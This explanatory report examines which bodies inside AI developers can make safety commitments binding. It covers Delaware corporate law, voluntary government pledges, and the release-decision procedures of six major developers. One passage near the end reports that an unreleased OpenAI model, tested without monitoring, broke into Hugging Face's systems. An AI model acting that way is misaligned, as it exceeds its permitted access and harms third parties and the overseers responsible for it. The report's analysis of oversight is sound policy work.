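# Which Body Inside an AI Developer Can Make Binding Safety Commitments

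## What makes a safety commitment binding, and who does what inside an AI developer

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will take or avoid some action to limit harm from its AI. AI developers here are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train and release advanced AI models. They make these commitments to governments, in policy documents, in blog posts and in interviews, and most of them are voluntary. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and US regulation of medical devices. Rost classes the developers' voluntary commitments as self-governance and finds that they have the weakest institutional design of the six, but notes that they are the arrangement actually in operation for the most capable systems.

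Companies keep these promises unevenly, as far as outsiders can tell. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had promised the US government. On the promise to secure model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Some of those 11 may have done more than they made public, which is partly why the study recommends that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment.

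A commitment is binding when someone has both the power and a reason to make the developer keep it, even if the developer later wants to act otherwise. Much depends on who holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to make a given decision, such as releasing a model, without another body's consent. The person who announces a safety commitment often does not hold this right.

### Four kinds of commitment

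Commitments differ in what they are about, and so in whose cooperation they need.

The simplest kind of safety commitment is a promise about an act, such as not releasing a model that has a specified capability. Keeping it depends on whoever decides on releases. Outsiders can usually see a public release, but not a model that the company runs only for its own staff.

A promise about resources sets aside money, people or compute (the computing power used to train and run models) for safety work. It depends on whoever draws up the budget, and outsiders can rarely check it. A footnote in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a similar problem. In 1950 the US agency running the Marshall Plan declared that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The plan was hard to believe because the agency had not settled the base figures, so nobody could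 have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A promised share of compute has the same defect unless the developer says what it is a share of and over what period.

A promise about procedure commits the developer to a step, such as an outside test before launch. The developer can still launch after a bad result without breaking its promise, unless it has also said what it will do in that case. A safety framework is the document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and much of a typical one consists of promises about procedure.

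A promise about permitted uses rules out certain customers or purposes, such as weapons. Keeping it depends partly on people outside the company. The developer has to write the limit into its contracts, be able to notice a breach, and be willing to cut off a paying customer.

### The bodies and their ordinary powers

Titles vary between companies, but the division of labour is broadly similar. A policy team deals with governments and drafts public positions, often including the safety commitments, but does not usually decide what the company trains or ships. A safety team tests models and builds safeguards, usually on compute that someone else allocates. The product division turns models into services, looks after customers and sets launch dates. Some developers also have an internal review group, which reads the test results and makes a recommendation to management. Whether its objection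 stops a launch depends entirely on the company's rules. The chief executive oversees all of these groups, settles disputes between them and can normally replace their leaders.

The board of directors delegates authority to the chief executive. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* the board manages the company or directs those who do. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual chain: stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages the staff. As an exception, the statute allows a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, to give some of the board's powers to other people. A safety body with a veto written into the charter would have a much stronger legal basis than one that management set up by memo.

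A board can also act through a committee of its own members. The committee may exercise the board's full power over any matter that a board resolution or the company's bylaws assign to it, but it may not change the bylaws or approve anything that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote. If the committee's authority rests on a resolution alone, the board can change or withdraw that authority by passing another resolution.

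Shareholders elect the board, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. A controlling shareholder can therefore replace a board that resists. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders generally need cause to remove them. And if the charter gives one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause.

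Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, works through this last rule. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a public sale of shares, the trust holds a special class of stock that elects a majority of the board. The founders' own company is to hold a different class, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust's stock has no vote on those matters, and Anthropic does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trust can therefore replace directors who would break a promise, but it cannot itself stop a release.

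A nonprofit parent can hold a similar right to choose directors. A parent company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, typically has more power because it owns the subsidiary's shares and so can change the subsidiary's leadership and budget.

Readers may not be able to tell from published commitments which of these bodies exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' frameworks item by item, and it gave one developer 0% on whether any governing body besides the board oversees decisions, because that developer's framework mentioned none.

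### What directors owe, and what a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of a Delaware company owe the company and its stockholders two duties, loyalty and care, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and not for oneself. Care means informing oneself before deciding, and courts find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the board had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith.

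Dropping a voluntary safety commitment is therefore, by default, a business decision like any other. But directors may not break the law for profit under their duty of loyalty, so this default does not cover a commitment that a statute also requires.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public benefit named in their charters. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board of such a company to balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term. Outsiders have little means of enforcing the requirement, however, because under the same section directors owe no duty to any member of the public on account of the public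 benefit. Directors also satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

A court applied these provisions to directors for the first time in July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe the case. A private company short of capital took money from two existing investors on terms that would lift their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary company that sells control, the directors' task is to get the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that in a public benefit corporation the task has to be the three-way balance, and dismissed the claims. Simmerman and colleagues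 conclude that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have a good deal of protection. (They practise at Wilson Sonsini, a firm that advises Anthropic, and Simmerman helped design its trust.)

That protection covers a board that holds back a profitable model to honour a safety commitment, and probably also one that weighs the same three interests and releases the model. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer on the ground that they thought him the wrong owner, a bind that a public benefit charter aims to avoid. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the same article that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic conceded, when explaining why it also wanted a trust, that the corporate form permits directors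 to balance public interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

### Why sincerity is not enough

A developer may make a promise sincerely and still break it because its situation changes. Schelling argues that people need promises wherever an agreement leaves one side with an incentive to cheat later, and that a promise is worth something only if the promisor has given up some freedom to go back on it. Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explains that the second is a privilege because "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." For example, nobody lends to a borrower whom no court can force to repay.

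Schelling's best-known illustration is a house buyer who is willing to pay $20,000 but wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing, but if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, his incentives change and the seller can see it. Schelling warns that the seller can then pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A commitment therefore holds only as long as the person who can waive it refuses to do so, and inside a company that person may be a colleague of the one who made it.

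Two of his other points are relevant to AI. He observes that loopholes and room for judgment make a threat less believable, because everyone expects the threatener to use them. The same surely applies to a promise to act on "unacceptable" risk when whoever made the promise decides what is unacceptable. He also notes that because the parties often cannot observe compliance, they may have to base the bargain on something they can observe, even if it is not quite what they care about.

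North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, apply the problem to rulers, whose position is closer than a bargainer's to that of a developer writing its own rules. Kings of England borrowed money and could also change the terms of the loans. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their principal back until 1628.

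Concern for reputation should have restrained the king, since defaulting would make it harder to borrow again. North and Weingast accept that reputation has some effect, but argue that it fails when a ruler's survival is at stake, usually in war, because he then needs money now and cares little about the future. They also cite medieval rulers who turned on one group of financiers after finding a larger source of funds. A developer that fears losing a race to its rivals, or has just found a much larger customer, faces similar pressures.

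After the revolution of 1688, the king needed the consent of Parliament, where the wealth holders sat, to impose new taxes or change the terms of loans. Parliament could audit spending, the king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and the dethroning of two predecessors made the threat of removal believable. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. A war with France explains why the government needed the money, but not why lenders supplied it at rates that fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s.

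A veto alone does not make a commitment binding. Cox argues in *Marketing Sovereign Promises* that a promise was credible to the extent that its holders could expect at least one body with a veto to block a law revising it. A rival school of historians stresses how free a governing majority remains to do as it likes. Under either view, we should look for someone who can block changes to the commitment and would want to.

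The comparison with England fails in one respect, to the developers' disadvantage. The king's creditors could refuse him the next loan and had seats in Parliament, whereas most safety commitments are meant to protect people who neither lend to the company nor elect its directors.

### The six checks

A promise is credible, then, when the promisor cannot cheaply undo it. Six questions test for that in an AI developer.

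| Check | Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who decides the promised act? | The body with the decision right made or formally adopted the promise | The promise comes from a team that can only advise |
| Resources | Who controls the compute, staff and access it needs? | The body that must keep the promise controls them | Another body can divert them |
| Amendment | Who can rewrite the promise? | A change needs consent from a body with a reason to refuse | The promisor can edit the text alone |
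| Tenure | Who can remove the body that made the promise? | Only someone who does not gain from a breach | The people whom the promise restrains |
| Override | Can a government customer set it aside? | The developer can refuse the work, or stop it, and bear the cost | The customer's terms or legal powers prevail |
| Enforcement | Can anyone outside enforce it? | An outsider can detect a breach and impose a cost | Outsiders can only complain |

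These checks can't be added up into a score, because some failures matter more than others. A promise that fails the decision check usually fails altogether, but one that no outsider can enforce may still hold if a body inside the company has a veto and wants to use it. For enforcement, Rost borrows a standard from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that outsiders be able to observe the conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences.

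Suppose a developer's policy chief sincerely tells a parliamentary committee that, before each new model launches, an outside laboratory will test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The test takes three weeks. The product chief, who sets launch dates, learns that a rival will release its model in ten days and schedules the developer's own launch in nine, which leaves too little time for the test.

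The promise fails the decision check because the policy chief has no say over the date. It fails the resources check because the laboratory needs early access to the model, and the product division grants that access. The company can amend the promise by telling the committee that it now tests "on a timeline appropriate to the risk", and the chief executive can replace a policy chief who objects. If a defence ministry wants the model that same week, nothing in the promise gives anyone grounds to refuse. The laboratory cannot sue because it has no contract, and the committee may not learn that the test came late.

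If the chief executive had made the same promise, backed by a board resolution barring any launch until the laboratory's report arrived, the product chief could not have chosen to launch on day nine. But the company would still have needed only a second board resolution to release the model untested.

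## Who signed the promise and what it requires

Before we can apply the six checks to a promise, we need to know who made it and what it obliges them to do. Public pledges are often vaguer about both than the headlines suggest, so we should read the wording closely.

The signatory's identity and office matter because a head of policy and a chief executive have authority over different decisions. The pledge's verb also matters. A company that "commits" to something accepts an obligation, one that "intends" to do it reports a plan, and one that "aims" to do it can fail without breaking its word. What the pledge requires also depends on which models it covers, when the company must act, what exceptions exist, and who decides whether one applies. Without a deadline, the company can always claim to be still working on it. A measure of success helps, although a number such as the 20% of compute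 that OpenAI pledged to safety work in 2023 is useful only if outsiders can see the accounts.

### One clause of the White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The text published by the White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, does not name the companies or the people who agreed on their behalf. Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives to the announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft sent their presidents, and Google and Meta sent their presidents of global affairs, whose departments deal with governments.

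The sixth commitment is about public reporting. Its central sentence and the lines after it are less firm than they first seem, as a phrase-by-phrase reading shows.

| Wording | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "commit to publish reports" | A document that outsiders can look for | When: a report six months after launch would do |
| "new significant" | A report on each major new model | Who decides that a release is significant |
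| "public releases" | Reports on models offered to the public | Models that the company runs only for its own staff |
| "within scope" | Reports on models beyond the industry frontier | Everything at or behind the frontier |
| "should include" | Safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and results of adversarial testing | How much testing is enough, and what counts as a bad result |
| "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" | Results on dangerous capabilities, with an exception | Who judges what is responsible: in practice, the company |

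The words "within scope" narrow the promise most. The July 2023 commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023, which would cover nearly every major model since, or the day of a model's release, which would cover only models more powerful than any already released.

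Eight more companies signed in September 2023. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* set the limit at the company's own most advanced model instead. Suppose the best model in the industry scores 90 on some overall measure and a company's own best scores 70. If the company releases a model that scores 80, the September text covers it, but the July text does not if its frontier moves as better models come out. Neither text covers a model that scores 65 overall but is unusually good at finding software flaws. The September promise was therefore probably wider for any company behind the leader.

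The September text also added that companies would test their models and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies write their own contracts, so they partly control what this exception covers.

Both versions use a weaker verb for how long the promise lasts. The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Because this is only a statement of intent, it would be hard to show that a company that dropped the commitments earlier had broken this part of the promise.

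### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues faced this vagueness when they scored the 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. This suggests that even careful readers with the same documents could not always tell whether a company had kept its promise.

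Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

After the security of model weights, the weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero. Companies may sensibly keep security measures secret, but they have good reason to advertise a reward scheme, so silence about a scheme is stronger evidence that it does not exist. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but it is inflated because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically. The average among the rest was 84%.

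One indicator is directly relevant to who holds power inside a developer. The companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues gave a point to each company whose documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection received the point, although OpenAI had the highest overall score.

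As with model weights, a company that scored zero may have done work it didn't publish, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish much. A company that earned a point might have done the same without signing, so the point isn't evidence that the pledge changed anything. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

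Several signatories of the promise to protect model weights largely did not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments address future commitments to particular companies or kinds of company, and that the commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment.

### Seoul: a promise not to build

Sixteen companies signed a more ambitious pledge in May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, but not Apple, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the organisations that signed but not the officers who agreed for them. The pledge was still gaining signatories in February 2025.

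The companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds them if safeguards cannot bring the risk back below the threshold. The Longterm Wiki's summary omits the condition about safeguards. The promise goes well beyond the White House clause because it uses the verb "commit" and covers development as well as release. A company could therefore, in principle, break it with a model that no customer ever uses.

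Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The promise's weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds and then decides whether its own model has crossed them, so a company could easily keep the promise by setting its thresholds high. Outsiders may not be able to check, because the companies are allowed to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

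At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

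### Two promises that met a product timetable

Google had already signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. The model immediately topped a widely used ranking of chatbots, so it plausibly fell within the scope of the July 2023 White House commitments on any reading. Google released it without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

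In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it gave little detail on safety. A longer technical report followed in June, when Google made the model generally available.

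In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including some by the UK's institute and other outside testers. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests its safety framework requires.

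It is unclear whether the late card breached the White House clause, which sets no deadline. Google could also argue that an experiment is not yet a "significant" public release, though that argument depends on a label Google chose itself. The argument is hard to accept because members of the public were already using the model and faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. But the clause's wording does not rule it out.

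xAI's case is simpler because there was a date. In February 2025 the company published an eight-page draft of its safety framework, which applied only to unspecified future models. The draft included a promise of a revised version within three months, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, put the deadline at 10 May. The day passed without a new version. TechCrunch reported that xAI had not acknowledged the lapse on its official channels, so there is no company account to set against the criticism.

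xAI published the finished framework on 20 August 2025, more than three months late. It does contain some numbers, such as a target that its models should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. One can argue about whether that is demanding enough, but nobody had to interpret anything to see that the company had missed its own deadline.

### The Paris Call and the White House accord of 2026

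The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies. Its published versions differ in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are the largest companies, and the others are Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the French presidency's own copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. Anyone who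 quotes the pledge should therefore give the version and its date.

According to both lists, chief executives signed for the companies, but neither list includes their names. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined the discussions by video, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Google and Meta did not sign, and xAI is on neither list. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks, but the United States and China stayed out.

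The wording of the section on developers varies in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no outside testing today could cite the last phrase in its defence. Developers merely "recognize the importance" of rules protecting internal researchers who report problems. They are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight, so a company could meet this commitment for years without having such a structure.

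The firmest promise is to implement mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Its only qualification is that the operations be within the developer's control, which presumably excludes copies of a model that others have already downloaded. But a developer can keep this promise without agreeing when to shut a model down. The signatories also set no deadline for building the mechanisms and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

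Less than six weeks earlier, Google, Meta and xAI had signed a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which at least names people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, not Altman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed the accord, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Stan also relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the accord's chief architect, with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and government officials, which would mean that one of the companies it is supposed to restrain largely wrote it.

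Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or timeline. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to monitor them during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, and bring in an outside auditor. The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. A chief executive can order the internal monitoring and hire the auditor, but only the board can create and empower one of its own committees, so the executives who signed cannot deliver that part of the promise alone.

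## Who decides whether a model is trained and released

Many of the promises described so far depend on the decision whether to release a model. The large developers publish documents explaining how they make this decision, and who has the final say differs between developers. The documents give much less detail on two earlier decisions, whether to start training a model and whether to let the company's own staff and AI agents use it. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its document between February and July 2026), so the date of any quoted version matters.

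### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify them.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send the report, with their decision, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit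 Trust only after approving it.

The one exception is when Anthropic uses what it calls marginal risk analysis, arguing that its models add little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A veto makes sense here because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. It will probably be the chief executive and the RSO, who could avoid the vote by relying on other arguments. The board and the trust would still receive the report and could object, but only after the decision had been made.

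The RSO approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", checks major contracts against the policy, oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, receives reports of suspected breaches and interprets the policy in doubtful cases. On a plain reading, the chief executive cannot approve a Risk Report without the RSO. However, the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints or removes the RSO. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, was already a co-founder and the chief science officer. Those roles presumably made him harder to replace than an ordinary employee, but they also gave him a stake in the research he had to approve.

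Anthropic can launch a model without publishing a new Risk Report. If one report comes out on 1 March, the next may not appear until 1 September, even if a model launches in May. The May launch would still need the RSO's approval if it counts as a "relevant" decision. Anthropic would also have to publish a separate risk analysis if it judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed in public.

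The policy also rarely requires Anthropic to hold a model back. It commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. In other cases Anthropic may pause but is not obliged to. It made this option explicit in April 2026 and explained that the earlier text already allowed it.

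Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. They are therefore usually commenting on a decision that the chief executive and the RSO have already made.

### OpenAI

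Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group has a large part in the process and management makes the final decision. These roles may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Before deployment, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests of its ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and improve AI itself. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risk assessments. The group decides whether the model has reached the "High" capability threshold or the upper one, "Critical", and it can ask for deeper testing first. If the model has reached either threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group then recommends deployment,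 asks for more evidence, or proposes additional safeguards or different launch conditions.

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the launch decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms, and it can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". There is a reasonable case for some rule of this kind, since a group could otherwise block a launch by never finishing its review, but this rule lets Leadership decide without waiting for the group's opinion even when the group is working at a normal pace.

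OpenAI can launch a model without its board's consent, but the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the European Union. It says the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. For details of who decides, it refers to the Preparedness Framework, so the decision still rests with the chief executive despite the firmer-sounding rule. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, oversees the risks.

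Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a provision for rivals that release dangerous models. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival's model is comparably dangerous and was released without them. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are more detailed than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's board does not have to approve the change.

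The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which carries out the assessments, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, an internal council decides whether to deploy a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. Staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and the company deploys the model only after an "appropriate" governance body finds the case adequate. That body can be the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or the Trust and Compliance Council. The council can veto deployment, although Google chooses which council to ask.

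The version of the rule in force in March 2025 required a council's approval before "general availability". Google called that month's public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, so the release would not have needed approval even if the model had reached one of the levels. When Google announced the September version, it described reviews before "external launches", which is a broader term.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assess a model with the help of experts, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Microsoft's framework from the same month gives the decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates. They receive the test results and a written recommendation, which must include an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. xAI's framework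 of August 2025 assigns responsibility for particular risks to "risk owners" but does not name anyone who approves or blocks a release.

The table shows the powers these documents grant over public release. In most companies the board could also overrule management under its general authority.

| Developer | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who is only informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
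| Anthropic | Staff specialists | No separate body; colleagues and outsiders comment | Chief executive and RSO | Either of the two; also the board or the trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role | The board and the trust in all other cases |
| OpenAI | Testing staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board, by reversing the decision | Safety and Security Committee, unless it chooses to review |
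| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | The same staff, through the safety case | An internal council | The same council | Not specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with experts | The same teams | A leadership team | The same leadership team | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff who run the evaluations | Staff, in a written recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | The same officers | Not specified |
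| xAI | Staff, including "risk owners" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

At five of the six companies, a person or group in management decides. The xAI document leaves this open. Only Anthropic requires consent from people outside management before some launches.

### Internal use and the start of training

A rule about public release, however strict, does not cover a model that only the company uses, and such a model can still do harm. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

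The developers' rules for internal use are looser than their rules for release. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to internal agents if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". It requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. In its document for regulators, OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but does not identify who approves it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists different safeguards for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale for external deployment. This division is useful, but someone still needs the authority to refuse approval when a safeguard is missing.

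At Anthropic, most of the published scrutiny of internal use comes after that use has begun. If the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage by the model or runaway AI research than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but staff may use the model in the meantime. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company made its decisions about internal use and whether they still look reasonable. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has gone further on one point by also requiring safety case reviews for large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

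None of the six frameworks clearly requires a named body to consent before a training run begins. Anthropic's comes closest, since the chief executive and the RSO decide on development plans that follow from a Risk Report. OpenAI can select a checkpoint to assess partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. Meta and Microsoft promise to stop development if they find a risk they cannot adequately reduce, but they can find one only once there is a model to test.

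Developers can fairly say that they cannot test a model before it exists. But they pay for a larger training run because of what they forecast it will produce, and they could require someone to approve the run based on that forecast. At present, starting training is mostly an ordinary management decision about how to use compute. A promise "not to develop" a dangerous model, like the one 16 companies made in Seoul, therefore depends on people whom the published procedures barely mention.

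### When the review came late or not at all

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such releases beforehand, but it had not approved this one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft denied on the record that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. About a week later, it confirmed that the tests had included results from an early version of the model, which the joint board had not reviewed beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the episode when an employee stopped one of them in the corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

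The joint board had the power of approval, the strongest formal power a review body can have. But Microsoft ran the search engine, and its staff could start the test without any action by the board. A veto works only if the people who operate the system will not, or cannot, proceed without approval. If nobody has a duty to report a missed approval, the directors who could punish it may learn of it only by chance.

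The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, into about a week that May to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that there had been enough time to complete them but that the company was rethinking its approach.

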